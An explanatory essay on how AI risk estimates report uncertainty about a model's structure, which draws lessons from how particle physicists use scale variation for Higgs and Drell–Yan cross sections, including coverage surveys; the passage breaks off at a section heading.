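# Reporting model-structure uncertainty in AI risk estimates: lessons from scale variation in physics

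## Parameters, structure and what an uncertainty range covers

An AI risk estimate is a number or range of numbers for how likely some harm from AI systems is and how bad it would be. It is based on a risk model, which is an explicit account of how a hazard leads to harm, with numbers attached to its parts. Governments have begun to ask for such estimates. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls on the developers of the most advanced systems to model and estimate "systemic" risks with state-of-the-art methods. The Code does not define those methods, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) found no consensus on what they are.

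Anyone who publishes an AI risk estimate should also say how far off it might be. The usual uncertainty range covers errors in a model's parameters but not errors in its structure, such as a wrong link between two steps or a pathway to harm that nobody thought of. Particle physicists have a related problem, because their predictions leave out terms that nobody has calculated. They have conventions for reporting the resulting error, and occasionally someone calculates the next term and finds out whether the reported error was large enough. The most important difference between the two fields is that a physicist knows what the missing terms are and could in principle calculate them, while an AI risk modeller usually does not know what is missing.

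### A small risk model of an attack

Take a criminal group that breaks into small companies, copies their files and demands a ransom. A simple risk model of its attacks is a single multiplication:

expected damage per year = A × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ) × D

A is the number of attempts per year and D is the damage from one successful attack. Each p is the chance that the attackers get through one step, given that they got through the earlier ones. The steps might be entering the network, running malicious code there, gaining an administrator's privileges and collecting the files. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation SaferAI, builds on this pattern. It multiplies how often someone starts an attack by the chance that the whole sequence succeeds and by the harm that follows. AI may change these inputs by drawing in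 more attackers, letting each of them try more often, making some steps easier or raising the damage. Uplift is the increase in an attacker's success, reach or speed that comes from using AI.

Parameter uncertainty is uncertainty about the right values for the numbers in a risk model when the model's form is taken as given. Murray and colleagues estimated that the step of running malicious code on a small company's machines has a 50 percent chance of success, with a range from 20 to 90, and noted that their source material was weak. When they tested an expert reviewer with a deliberately inflated version of the estimate, the reviewer disputed the number but not the step itself, suggesting 60 percent with a range from 40 to 80.

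Structural uncertainty is uncertainty about whether the risk model has the right steps, links, functional forms and pathways. The formula above assumes that every attempt has the same, independent chance of success, but real attackers learn. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into handing over access), where the first hundred failures inform the hundred-and-first attempt, so a risk model that treats the attempts as independent and alike will understate the chance of an eventual breach. A better value for p would not fix this, because the chance changes from one attempt to the next.

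Completeness uncertainty is the part of structural uncertainty that comes from pathways the risk model leaves out. The formula describes human criminals and has no term for an AI agent that attacks on its own. Experts had suggested such novel combinations to Murray and colleagues, for instance AI agents attacking autonomous vehicles with AI worms. The team's selection method favoured historically common scenarios, which they thought defensible because novel attacks would probably make up only a small part of the risk over the following twelve months. Modellers can account for unlisted routes with a "leak" term, which gives harm some chance of occurring through a path outside the diagram. Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity, but said they did not claim to have included every path.

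Nuclear engineers have long used nearly the same division. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses it in NUREG-1855, its guidance on uncertainty in reactor risk assessments, but treats completeness as separate from model uncertainty. The guidance also distinguishes omissions the analyst knows about, such as a missing earthquake analysis, from those nobody has recognised. An analyst can put an upper bound on the risk from known omissions, but the NRC relies on other protections, such as safety margins, against unrecognised ones.

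These kinds are less distinct than their definitions suggest. The NRC concedes that changing a parameter can subtly change the form of the model. In the attack formula, for example, setting one of the p's to 1 deletes a step. The model's level of detail also shifts uncertainty from one kind to another. An expert who judges whether a state-backed group will get into a network draws on everything they know about break-ins, including routes that nobody has written down. Splitting that judgement into six sub-steps makes each one easier to estimate, but the risk model then contains only the routes that someone has written down. Murray and colleagues therefore stop splitting a step when the choice of sub-steps would add more error than it removes.

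### From uncertain inputs to a range

Many of the inputs have little or no data, so modellers turn to expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probabilities or quantities, with ranges, from experts. Murray and colleagues follow a protocol called IDEA ("Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate"). The experts first make their estimates alone, then discuss them as a group and revise them, and the team combines the revised figures. For each input, an expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value and a best guess, then states how confident they are, from 50 to 100 percent, that the true value lies between the two bounds. Eliciting the bounds this way is meant to reduce overconfidence.

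The next stage is Monte Carlo simulation, which carries the uncertainty of the inputs through to the output by random sampling. The analyst fits a probability distribution to each elicited range. A computer then draws one value from each distribution, puts the values into the formula, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 90 percent of the answers, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, give a 90 percent range.

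In the method of Murray and colleagues, the draws represent the experts' uncertainty about averages, not variation between good and bad years. The 95th percentile is therefore a high estimate of the average yearly damage, though it is easy to misread as the damage in the worst year out of twenty. Murray and colleagues say that their method probably underestimates the total risk where a few enormous events dominate the losses.

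The more serious limit is that every draw uses the same formula. Suppose the attack has two sub-steps, with chances p₁ and p₂. If the attackers need both, the chance of success is p₁ × p₂, which is lower than either number. If either one is enough and the two are independent, it is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), which is higher than either. The analyst chooses between these formulas before sampling starts, and the sampling cannot reveal a wrong choice. The NRC gives a similar example from reactors, where engineers may be unsure whether a safety system needs one working pump or two. Touzet and colleagues distinguish estimation error, which more data can shrink, from approximation error, which comes from the model's simplified form and remains however much data is collected. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their experts' ranges reflect uncertainty "within the bounds of the model".

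Dependence between the inputs is also part of a model's structure. Ten parameters form forty-five pairs that might be correlated, and according to Jackson and colleagues, most current risk models assume that none are. This assumption is rarely justified. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it escape detection. When the probabilities of several steps tend to be high or low together, their product varies more than it would if they were independent, so a range computed by assuming independence is too narrow. Murray and colleagues reduce the problem by taking all the inputs for a given draw from the same expert, which keeps a pessimist's estimates together.

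Analysts could also sample the structure by writing down several rival risk models and giving each a weight. The NRC describes this as possible but not typical, with a 1990 reactor study and a procedure for earthquake hazards as notable exceptions. Even then, the range covers only the structures that somebody has thought to write down.

### Coverage, and why a threshold needs it

Coverage is the share of stated ranges that turn out to contain the later, better result. If a group has published a hundred 90 percent ranges and sixty of them contained the later result, its coverage is 60 percent. Statisticians define coverage using the true value instead of the later result. The certainty an analyst announces beforehand, 90 percent in this example, is only the nominal coverage, as the Swiss university EPFL explains in its entry on the subject. Coverage is a property of the procedure that produces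 the ranges, because any single range either contains the answer or misses it.

Cowan (2017), in *Statistics*, a chapter for particle physicists, describes confidence intervals as constructed to cover the true value. The construction works as long as the assumed description of the data is right. The range from a sampled risk model has no such guarantee, because its "90 percent" comes from the experts' confidence in their own numbers and from a formula that the procedure does not test.

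This matters when a regulator compares the range with a limit. The US aviation regulator, for example, requires that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Murray and colleagues hope that risk models will allow comparable claims about AI, such as that a certain benchmark score implies, with 90 percent confidence, more than a billion dollars of expected annual damage. Suppose a regulator tolerates some level of average damage, and a developer's 90 percent range ends just below it. If such ranges contain the true figure nine times in ten, and miss equally often on either side, the chance that it lies above the limit is about one in twenty. If they contain it only half the time, and nearly always miss by being too low, the chance is close to one in two. The range is the same in both cases, so a regulator that doesn't know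 the coverage can't tell which case it is in.

Omissions probably make risk estimates too low, because a forgotten pathway can only add damage. Participants in the workshop behind Jackson and colleagues' paper thought that many current methods may give only lower bounds on risk. Lower bounds help in comparing countermeasures, but checking risk against a threshold requires an upper bound. For biological attacks, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes multiplying ranges of uplift at each stage to get a distribution for the chance of success, then tying safety triggers to its percentiles. Those percentiles still don't account for anything the chain of stages leaves out. The NRC often compares the mean of the distribution with its guidelines instead, which avoids arguments over percentiles, but the mean depends on the same formula as the percentiles.

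The most direct way to test uncertainty ranges is to compare old ones with what happened, as insurers check flood models against flood records. Jackson and colleagues explain that this isn't possible for AI risk models because the catastrophes have not occurred and near misses are poorly documented. The coverage of these models is therefore unknown, but not necessarily poor.

### Cross sections, couplings and orders

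Physicists at colliders are better placed to check. The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, for example, collides protons and records what comes out. A cross section measures how likely a given outcome is, such as the production of a Higgs boson. It has units of area, as if each proton were a target of that size, and multiplying it by a measure of the beams' intensity gives the expected rate of events.

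Nobody can calculate most of these cross sections exactly. Physicists get close by exploiting a small number, the coupling, which sets the strength of a force. For the strong force, which binds quarks into protons, it is about 0.118 at energies around the mass of the Z boson. They expand the prediction in powers of the coupling α, a series that Tackmann (2024), in *Beyond Scale Variations*, writes in general form as

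f(α) = f₀ + f₁α + f₂α² + f₃α³ + …

Physicists have to calculate the coefficients f₀, f₁ and so on one after another, and each is much harder than the last. The order of a prediction is the number of terms it includes. Leading order (LO) stops at f₀, next-to-leading order (NLO) adds f₁α, NNLO adds f₂α² and N3LO adds f₃α³. Soyez (2025) writes the core of a proton collision as the same kind of series in *QCD*, a set of lecture slides named after the theory of the strong force. In many processes the first term already contains a power or two of the coupling, but it still counts as leading order.

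The terms beyond the last calculated one are the missing higher orders, and omitting them causes a truncation error. This error is not random, because repeating the calculation gives the same number. Recording more collisions makes the measurement more precise but does not change the prediction. Truncation error is also separate from parameter uncertainty, which comes from imperfect knowledge of inputs such as the value of the coupling and the make-up of the proton. A truncated series would still be off if those inputs were known exactly. Physicists rely on the terms shrinking, so that the first missing one matters most. Tackmann notes that this cannot hold forever, since the coefficients can eventually grow faster than the powers of α fall. In practice, physicists work at orders where, by experience, this has not yet happened.

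At NNLO, a physicist therefore lacks one specific quantity, the value of f₃. Tackmann stresses that this coefficient has an exact definition and a true value, that physicists know which power of α multiplies it, and that they know in principle how to calculate it even when they lack the means. The attack formula has no defined "next" pathway to calculate, no small number that limits such a pathway's contribution, and no reason to expect the first omitted pathway to outweigh all the others together. Nuclear and aerospace engineers can at least specify and bound most of the ways their systems fail, but Jackson and colleagues argue that this does not hold for general-purpose AI in open-ended settings.

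There are exceptions on both sides. Parton showers, which simulate the sprays of particles radiated in a collision, start from a limit around which nobody knows the structure of the expansion, even in principle. Tackmann accepts that the error there is harder to estimate. Murray and colleagues can name some of what they left out, such as the chance that more criminals will try once they are more likely to succeed.

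Still, a series with a definite next term gives physicists a test. In scale variation, they commonly change an arbitrary scale in the calculation up and down by a factor of two and report how far the result moves. When somebody calculates the next order, they can check whether the new result falls inside that range. Tackmann warns that a clear miss shows the earlier range was too small, but a hit does not show it was large enough. If it did, perfect agreement would prove that the earlier prediction had no uncertainty. Judging the convention therefore takes a record of many predictions.

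## Higgs production: how scale variation works

The scale in scale variation is an energy that physicists have to choose before they can calculate a cross section, and proton collisions require two. The strength of the strong force, called its coupling, depends on the energy at which one measures it, and the renormalisation scale is the energy at which physicists take its value. The factorisation scale separates two parts of the calculation. The first part uses parton distributions, which give the share of a proton's momentum that each kind of quark and gluon carries, and the second covers the collision between one of these particles from each proton. A gluon that splits off just before the collision could belong to either part, and the factorisation scale determines which.

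Neither scale has a physical meaning. If physicists could add up the whole series, they would get the same answer for every choice of scales, because changes in the coupling would cancel changes in the coefficients. A truncated series lacks some of the terms needed for this cancellation, so its result still depends on the scales. Tackmann calls this remaining dependence an artefact of the calculation that gives only a sense of how big the missing terms might be.

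### The range for a toy series

Take the series f₀ + f₁α + f₂α² + …, with f₀ and f₁ both equal to 1 and a coupling of 0.118. The NLO prediction is 1 + 0.118 = 1.118. Moving the renormalisation scale replaces α with a slightly different coupling, which Tackmann writes as

α̃ = α(1 + b₀α + b₁α² + …)

For the strong force, halving the scale makes b₀ about 0.85, and doubling it makes b₀ about −0.85. With the new coupling, the NLO prediction becomes

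1 + α̃ = 1 + α + b₀α² + …

The two versions agree on every calculated term but differ by b₀α², which has the same power of the coupling as the first missing term. Halving the scale therefore raises the prediction by about 0.85 × 0.118² = 0.012, and doubling it lowers the prediction by about as much. A physicist would report 1.118 ± 0.012. In the complete series, changing the coupling also changes the second coefficient from f₂ to f₂ − b₀f₁, which cancels the difference at this order.

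If the true value of f₂ is 3, the missing term is 3 × 0.118² = 0.042, about 3.5 times the range, and the NNLO result of 1.160 lies well outside it. Scale variation could not have revealed this, because the size of the range, b₀f₁α², depends on f₁, which the physicist already knows, and not on f₂. If f₁ were 0.1, the range would shrink to about 0.001, whatever the value of f₂. Tackmann gives two reasons the range can be too small as a result. A known coefficient may be small by accident, or the next order may introduce something new, such as collisions between kinds of particles that did not contribute before.

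The large coefficient does affect the range one order later, at NNLO, where the main part of the shift is [2b₀(f₂ − b₀f₁) + b₁f₁]α³. In the toy series that is about 0.008 upwards and 0.010 downwards, so the NNLO range is hardly narrower than the NLO one.

### The choices behind a range

Real calculations have two scales to vary. In the seven-point version, physicists multiply each scale by a half, one or two, which gives nine combinations, and drop the two that double one scale while halving the other. Anastasiou, Duhr and colleagues (2016), in *High precision determination of the gluon fusion Higgs boson cross-section*, warn that a large gap between the scales can introduce needlessly large logarithms into the result. The reported range, called the envelope, runs from the lowest of the seven results to the highest. As Tackmann explains, all seven shifts probe the same missing terms, so physicists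 do not combine them as if they were separate errors. A simpler three-point version moves both scales together.

The factor of two is a convention, and physicists do not always follow it. The LHC Higgs Working Group publishes the reference predictions that experiments at the collider use. Its current recommendations, *Predictions for Inclusive Production Cross Sections of the Higgs Boson* (Hayes, Karlberg et al., 2026), use a factor of three for Higgs bosons produced together with a W or Z boson. In the toy series, a factor of three would widen the range from 0.012 to 0.019. The uncertainty also depends on how physicists sample the scales. For a single Higgs prediction, the group's 2016 recommendations gave an uncertainty of +0.2 and −2.4 percent from sweeping both scales together, and ±3.0 percent from a symmetrised seven-point variation.

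The central scale is harder to settle. The mass of the Higgs boson, 125 GeV in the energy units physicists use for masses, is an obvious candidate, but so is half of it. Anastasiou, Duhr and colleagues (2015) calculated the cross section both ways in *Higgs boson gluon-fusion production in N3LO QCD*. With half the mass as the central scale, the prediction was 44.3 picobarns (pb, a very small unit of area), with a range from 43.1 to 44.4. With the full mass, it was 43.1 pb, and the range, from 41.2 to 44.3, was more than twice as wide.

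Physicists chose half the Higgs mass as the central scale partly because the series converges faster there, and partly because the ordinary calculation agrees there with resummation, a technique that adds up one class of terms to all orders. These are sensible reasons, but they mean physicists chose the centre of the range after seeing how the known terms behaved. The choice also affects the central value. For collisions at 8 TeV, an earlier official recommendation was 19.3 pb, with a theory uncertainty of +7.2 and −7.8 percent. The 2016 calculation gave 21.4 pb, about 11 percent more. Anastasiou and colleagues attribute the difference to the choice of scale, the new N3LO terms, updated values for the coupling and the parton distributions, and smaller changes in how they treated quark masses.

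### Four orders of the Higgs cross section

About 90 percent of the Higgs bosons at the Large Hadron Collider come from gluon fusion, according to *RVV×V* (2025). In gluon fusion, a gluon from one proton merges with a gluon from the other through a loop of quarks, mostly top quarks, to make a Higgs boson. Physicists can calculate the series to high orders by treating the top quark as infinitely heavy and then correcting for its real mass. The leading term contains two powers of the coupling, so even the leading-order result depends on the scales.

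The table gives the values that Anastasiou and colleagues obtained in 2016 for collisions at 13 TeV, with both scales set to half the Higgs mass. The scale range is half the difference between the highest and lowest results, as a percentage of their midpoint, when both scales are varied together from a quarter of the Higgs mass to the full mass.

| Order | Cross section | Change from previous order | Scale range |
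|---|---|---|---|
| LO | 15.05 pb | – | ±14.8% |
| NLO | 34.66 pb | +130% | ±16.6% |
| NNLO | 43.65 pb | +26% | ±8.8% |
| N3LO | 45.06 pb | +3% | ±1.9% |

The first two ranges were too small. A physicist with only the LO result would have reported an uncertainty of about 15 percent, but the next term more than doubled the prediction. The NLO range was slightly wider but smaller than the NNLO correction of 26 percent. Before 2015, physicists had an NNLO range of about 9 percent from a method that had failed for this process at both earlier orders.

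Several groups tried to do better by estimating the N3LO term from partial knowledge. Most quoted very small errors, but their estimates differed substantially. One method assumes that certain factors of π², which account for much of the first correction, recur in a predictable pattern at every order. Anastasiou and colleagues tested this method on one coefficient of the series. It predicted a third-order value of about −555 from the terms through NNLO, but the true value was about +1,124.

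The complete N3LO calculation came in 2015 and was the first for any process at a proton collider. Anastasiou and colleagues found that the new term raised the cross section by 2.2 percent, well inside the NNLO range. With newer inputs, the increase was about 3 percent in 2016, and *The inclusive Higgs boson cross-section in gluon-gluon fusion in soft-virtual approximation* (2025) puts it at about 3.5 percent, which the NNLO range still covers. The range shrank from 8.8 percent at NNLO to 1.9 percent at N3LO.

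One success after two failures is weak evidence for trusting the much narrower N3LO range, so in 2016 Anastasiou and colleagues looked for other signs of large missing terms. They multiplied out two factors of the formula in two ways that differ only beyond N3LO, and the results differed by well under 2 percent. They also tried four variants of resummation, which all stayed within the range when the scale was between a quarter of the Higgs mass and the full mass. Outside that interval, the variants could differ widely. They could have used resummation to quote an even smaller scale uncertainty, but they thought the smaller figure was unrealistic and didn't use it.

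Hayes and colleagues report that an approximate N4LO result lowers the cross section at 13.6 TeV by only 0.1 percent and shrinks the lower side of the seven-point range from −3.9 to −2.3 percent. This is encouraging, but the approximation includes only the leading effects near the threshold, where the colliding gluons have barely enough energy to make a Higgs boson. Such approximations leave out quark-gluon collisions, which at N3LO partly offset the scale dependence of the gluon-gluon collisions. The good result at NNLO also does not carry over to other processes. Heinrich (2022) notes in *High precision theory predictions in the Higgs sector* that seven-point ranges at NNLO often miss the N3LO value in Higgs and vector boson production.

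### The 2016 uncertainty budget

The 1.9 percent range covers only the missing orders in the simplified calculation, which treats the top quark as infinitely heavy. The full 2016 prediction was 48.58 pb. After a correction for the top quark's mass at leading order, the four orders of the series contributed 16.00, 20.84, 9.56 and 1.49 pb. Using exact quark masses at NLO subtracted 2.05 pb, a further top-mass correction at NNLO added 0.34 pb, and electroweak effects, which involve W and Z bosons, added 2.40 pb. Each piece had its own source of error, and Anastasiou and colleagues listed the errors separately. The table compares their error budget with the one Hayes and colleagues published ten years later, both for 13 TeV.

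| Source of error | 2016 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing higher orders, from scale variation | +0.2% / −2.4% | +0.3% / −3.3% |
| N3LO term calculated as a truncated expansion | ±0.4% | none |
| Parton distributions available only at NNLO | ±1.2% | ±2.3% |
| Electroweak terms | ±1.0% | ±1.0% |
| Top, bottom and charm masses | ±0.8% | ±0.3% |
| Approximate top-mass effects at NNLO | ±1.0% | included in the line above |
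| Sum of the theory items | +4.6% / −6.7% | +3.9% / −7.0% |
| Measured inputs: parton distributions and coupling | ±3.2% | +2.7% / −2.3% |

Only the first line of the 2016 budget comes from scale variation. The other theory items rest on separate arguments, each involving some judgement. The N3LO term was an expansion with 37 terms, and the team estimated its error by multiplying the change from the last ten terms by ten. For the parton distributions, moving from NLO to NNLO had changed the cross section by 2.3 percent, and the team assumed that the next step would change it by half as much.

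The calculation of the mixed strong and electroweak terms treated the W and Z bosons as heavier than the Higgs boson, although they are lighter. Different ways of estimating the resulting error gave values from 0.2 to 1.3 percent, and the team chose 1 percent. Nobody knew the effect of the bottom and charm quarks at NNLO, so the team assumed that it would be as large relative to the top quark's contribution as at NLO. They then multiplied the result by 1.3, because two accepted definitions of quark mass disagreed by about 30 percent on the size of the effect.

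Anastasiou and colleagues added the theory items linearly, which allows for all the errors pointing the same way. They combined the errors in the measured inputs (1.9 percent from the parton distributions and 2.6 percent from the coupling) in quadrature, taking the square root of the sum of the squares. Quadrature gives a smaller total and suits independent errors with a statistical meaning. Applied to the theory items, it would have cut the downward uncertainty from 6.7 to about 3.1 percent. But the theory items did not come with probabilities, and there was no guarantee that they were independent. Hayes and colleagues still add theory items linearly. They expect this to give a conservative estimate for two of the quark-mass terms, whose scale variations move in opposite directions at NLO.

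The working group's 2016 report offered experimenters two ways to interpret the total theory uncertainty, either as a flat range certain to contain the true value or as a Gaussian range with a 68 percent chance of containing it. The calculation itself does not favour either reading. To get a Gaussian figure, Hayes and colleagues divide the larger side of the summed theory uncertainty by √3, the ratio of a flat distribution's half-width to its standard deviation. The 7.0 percent theory uncertainty in the 2026 budget then becomes about 4.0 percent.

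The budget also left out one known disagreement. The ABM12 set of parton distributions, which comes with a lower value of the coupling, gave a cross section of 45.07 pb, 7 percent below the main prediction and outside the 3.2 percent allowed for measured inputs. The team printed this next to their own result as a separate prediction instead of widening the range to include it.

### What later calculations changed

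Physicists have since calculated several of the terms that the 2016 budget could only allow for. A complete N3LO calculation replaced the truncated expansion and removed the truncation uncertainty. Exact NNLO calculations with the real top-quark mass removed another item, putting the top-mass correction at about 0.15 pb, compared with 0.34 ± 0.49 pb in the 2016 budget. The budget also allowed 0.40 pb for an item that consisted mainly of the interference between top and bottom quarks at NNLO. That interference turned out to be about 0.02 pb.

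Calculations of the electroweak terms with the real W and Z masses shifted the cross section by about half a percent, within the 1 percent uncertainty allowed for them. Heinrich wrote in 2022 that this uncertainty had fallen to about 0.6 percent. The working group kept it at 1 percent because the part of the correction involving incoming quarks is still missing.

The allowance for the parton distributions did much worse. Two groups have now produced approximate N3LO versions of these distributions. Hayes and colleagues report that moving from the NNLO to the N3LO version of the groups' combined set lowers the cross section by 3.8 percent at 13.6 TeV, more than three times the 2016 allowance. The groups disagree on the size of the drop, with one finding 5.2 percent and the other 2.1 percent. The working group therefore kept the NNLO distributions for its main prediction and doubled the allowance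 to 2.3 percent, while conceding that even this does not fully cover the shift. The drop roughly cancels the rise from the N3LO term in the collision calculation, so moving both the collision and the parton distributions from NNLO to N3LO lowers the cross section by only 0.5 percent.

The allowance for missing higher orders grew for a different reason. In 2016 the team used a definition of the top-quark mass that changes with the renormalisation scale, which partly offset the scale dependence of the rest of the calculation. The 2026 recommendation keeps the mass fixed and uses the three-point variation instead of a sweep. The lower side of the range went from −2.4 to −3.3 percent mainly because of the new mass definition, and physicists had not learned anything that made the missing terms look larger.

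The central value moved by 1.1 percent over the decade, to 48.04 pb. At 14 TeV, the total uncertainty, including that from the measured inputs, went from +5.6 and −7.4 percent to +4.7 and −7.4 percent, so the downward side did not improve. Experimenters expect to measure the same cross section to within 1.6 percent after the collider's next upgrade.

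## Drell–Yan production: when the next result fell outside the range

In Higgs production, the N3LO result fell inside the NNLO range. When physicists made the same comparison for Drell–Yan production in 2020, the N3LO result fell outside the range, even though the series had seemed to converge much faster than the Higgs series.

In Drell–Yan production, a quark from one colliding proton annihilates with an antiquark from the other to produce a photon or a Z boson, which decays into two charged leptons, such as an electron and a positron. A variant produces a W boson, which decays into a charged lepton and a neutrino. The photon is "virtual", meaning that it exists only briefly and can have a mass, which equals the mass of the lepton pair.

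Lepton pairs are easy to distinguish from the other particles produced in a collision, so experimenters use them to calibrate detectors and measure beam intensity. Physicists also use Drell–Yan data to determine the parton distributions, and must subtract Drell–Yan pairs when they search for new particles. A small error in the prediction can therefore affect many other results.

### A two percent correction and a one percent range

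Duhr, Dulat and Mistlberger (2020), in *The Drell-Yan cross section to third order in the strong coupling constant*, calculated the N3LO term for lepton pairs from a virtual photon. Chen, Gehrmann and colleagues (2021), in *Di-lepton Rapidity Distribution in Drell-Yan Production to Third Order in QCD*, checked it with a different method. The table gives their cross sections for proton collisions at 13 TeV and a lepton-pair mass of 100 GeV, in femtobarns (fb, thousandths of a picobarn). The ranges come from the seven-point variation around a central scale of 100 GeV.

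| Order | Cross section | Change from previous order | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| LO | 339.6 fb | – | 302.1 to 373.7 fb |
| NLO | 391.3 fb | +15.2% | 374.6 to 402.1 fb |
| NNLO | 390.1 fb | −0.3% | 386.0 to 393.2 fb |
| N3LO | 382.1 fb | −2.1% | 379.0 to 384.7 fb |

The N3LO term lowered the prediction by 8.0 fb, but the NNLO range extended only 4.1 fb below the NNLO prediction. The NNLO and N3LO ranges do not overlap, although the earlier, wider NLO range does contain the N3LO result.

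Duhr and colleagues found that the correction lowers the cross section by 4.8 percent at a lepton-pair mass of 30 GeV, 2.2 percent at 90 GeV and 1.5 percent at 150 GeV. The NNLO and N3LO ranges do not overlap for masses between about 50 and 400 GeV. Halving the central scale, which had helped the Higgs series converge, made no difference.

The same thing happens with the heavier bosons. *Charged Current Drell-Yan Production at N3LO* (Duhr, Dulat and Mistlberger, 2020) found almost the same correction for W bosons as for photons, about −2.4 percent at the W boson's mass, and the ranges did not overlap at masses from about 50 to 550 GeV. *Inclusive Production Cross Sections at N3LO* (Baglio, Duhr and colleagues, 2022) added the Z boson and compared several collision energies for lepton-pair masses between 40 and 180 GeV. At 13 TeV, the ranges did not overlap. At 100 TeV, they were much wider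 but still did not overlap at the larger masses. At 1.96 TeV, the energy of the former Tevatron collider, the gap appeared only at small masses. Replacing one proton with an antiproton changed little.

A mistake in the original calculation is unlikely to explain why the next result fell outside the range. Chen and colleagues obtained a correction of −7.98 fb, with a numerical error of 0.36 fb, compared with −8.03 fb in the original. They also calculated the cross section at different values of rapidity, a measure of the lepton pair's motion along the beam. The correction was about −2 percent across most of the rapidity spectrum, and the two ranges overlapped only at its far end, and only slightly there.

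Physicists also expect the dependence on the renormalisation and factorisation scales to shrink with every order. When Duhr and colleagues varied one scale at a time for a lepton-pair mass of 100 GeV, the range from the renormalisation scale shrank substantially between NNLO and N3LO, but the range from the factorisation scale grew. They caution that this depends on the lepton-pair mass and the collision energy. Even so, it shows that adding a correct term to a prediction can widen its range.

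### Large terms that cancel

Several kinds of collision, called channels, contribute to Drell–Yan production beyond leading order. At 100 GeV, the N3LO contributions in the original calculation were −15.3 fb from quark–gluon collisions, +5.0 fb from quark–antiquark, +2.1 fb from gluon–gluon and +0.2 fb from quark–quark. They add up to −8.0 fb, about half the size of the quark–gluon contribution.

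The cancellation was much more complete at NNLO. Baglio and colleagues found that it reduced the total roughly tenfold at 13 and 100 TeV over a wide span of masses. Chen and colleagues attribute both the small NNLO correction and the small NNLO range to this cancellation.

A small NNLO term produces a narrow scale-variation range. At 100 GeV the term is only −1.2 fb. It contains two powers of the coupling, and halving the renormalisation scale raises the coupling by about 10 percent, so the term grows in magnitude by about 20 percent, or 0.2 fb. A term ten times as large would have grown by more than 2 fb. Because the large individual contributions cancelled, the correction was small, which suggested that the series had converged, and the range was too narrow to show that it had not.

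Bonvini (2020), in *Probabilistic definition of the perturbative theoretical uncertainty from missing higher orders*, notes that all channels in proton collisions are open from NNLO onwards, and that scale variation typically does better from there. Bonvini calls Drell–Yan production a remarkable exception. New channels therefore do not explain why the next Drell–Yan result fell outside the range.

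Duhr and colleagues consider a correction of a few percent normal at N3LO, so they do not think the series has broken down. They conclude that physicists should distrust ranges based only on conventional scale variation.

They also caution that the parton distributions were available only at NNLO, as in the 2016 Higgs calculation. Estimated the same way, the resulting error was 2.3 to 2.7 percent for masses up to 110 GeV, about as large as the N3LO correction at 100 GeV. The cancellation also makes the total more sensitive to changes in the distributions. If better data raised the gluon distribution slightly and left the quark distributions unchanged, one of the large opposing terms would grow without the other, and the total would change by much more than the gluon distribution had.

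In the W boson paper, Duhr and colleagues wonder whether true N3LO distributions would bring the prediction back inside the NNLO range. Those distributions could instead widen the gap. Baglio and colleagues add that the split between channels depends on the convention used to define the distributions, so the cancellation might look different under another convention. For these reasons, the 2020 photon paper recommends treating the errors from missing terms and lower-order distributions as a single uncertainty.

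A physicist comparing the NNLO prediction with data would also have allowed for errors in the measured distributions and the coupling, which come to about 2.4 percent near 100 GeV. The total uncertainty would then have included the N3LO result, but only by luck, because both predictions used the same distributions and coupling, so errors in those inputs cannot have caused the difference between them.

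This protection largely disappears in ratios, where shared errors cancel. Duhr and colleagues calculated the ratio of the cross sections for producing positive and negative W bosons. At NLO the ratio was 1.342, with an uncertainty of about 0.1 percent when the scales of the two cross sections were varied together and more than 8 percent when they were varied separately. The NNLO ratio was 1.348, about 0.4 percent higher, so the first range was several times too narrow and the second about twenty times too wide.

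They also tried using the size of the last correction as the uncertainty, which gave 1 percent at NLO and worked well elsewhere. But this estimate falls to zero wherever two successive orders happen to agree, as the LO and NLO ratios do near 700 GeV. They therefore suggest comparing several estimates instead of relying on one.

### How often the next result falls outside

In *An extensive survey of the estimation of uncertainties from missing higher orders*, Bagnaschi, Cacciari and colleagues (2014) measured how often the scale-variation range at one order contained the next order's result, using more than thirty quantities. They then repeated the test, varying the scale by factors other than two.

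They treated two groups of processes separately. The first has no incoming hadrons (particles made of quarks, such as protons) and includes Higgs boson decays and electron–positron collisions. The second consists of proton collisions, for which they also had to choose parton distributions. They could use NNLO distributions throughout or match the distributions to the order of each calculation.

| Predictions tested | Coverage with a factor of two | Factor needed for 68% coverage |
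|---|---|---|
| No incoming hadrons, LO | about 50% | close to 4 |
| No incoming hadrons, NLO | about 50% | 2.5 to 3 |
| Proton collisions, NLO, NNLO distributions throughout | about 40% | about 3 |
| Proton collisions, NLO, matched distributions | under 30% | just over 4 |

For proton collisions at LO, the ranges did not cover the size of the next correction, as physicists had already expected. The matched distributions gave the worst result. They also come closer to what a physicist would have published at the time, since someone working at NLO would normally use NLO distributions.

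Bagnaschi and colleagues suggest a factor of three to four for reading the range as a 68 percent interval. The width of the range grows roughly with the logarithm of the factor, so a factor of four makes it about twice as wide as a factor of two does. For Drell–Yan at 100 GeV, a factor of four would extend the lower side of the NNLO range from 4.1 to about 8.2 fb, barely enough to include the drop of 8.0 fb. A factor of three would extend it to only about 6.5 fb.

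These percentages are rough because checking an NLO range requires an NNLO result, and only eight of the proton-collision quantities had one. Coverage of 40 percent therefore means about three hits out of eight. The survey's formula for the sampling error of such a success rate gives a 68 percent interval from about 25 to 55 percent. A single result also shifts the coverage by 12.5 percentage points, and some misses were narrow. For pairs of top quarks, the NLO range ended at 244.32 picobarns and the NNLO result was 244.36.

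The tests are also not independent, so they provide less evidence than their number suggests. Three of the eight proton-collision quantities concern positive W bosons, negative W bosons and Z bosons, which have nearly the same corrections. Six of the quantities without incoming hadrons are different measures of the same three-jet events (a jet is a spray of particles).

The published figures show that positive W bosons and Z bosons both passed the test at NLO. They passed because large terms cancelled, leaving an NNLO correction of only about −0.4 percent. This cancellation in Drell–Yan production raised the coverage measured in 2014, but it also made the NNLO range too narrow.

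### Ranges with a stated probability

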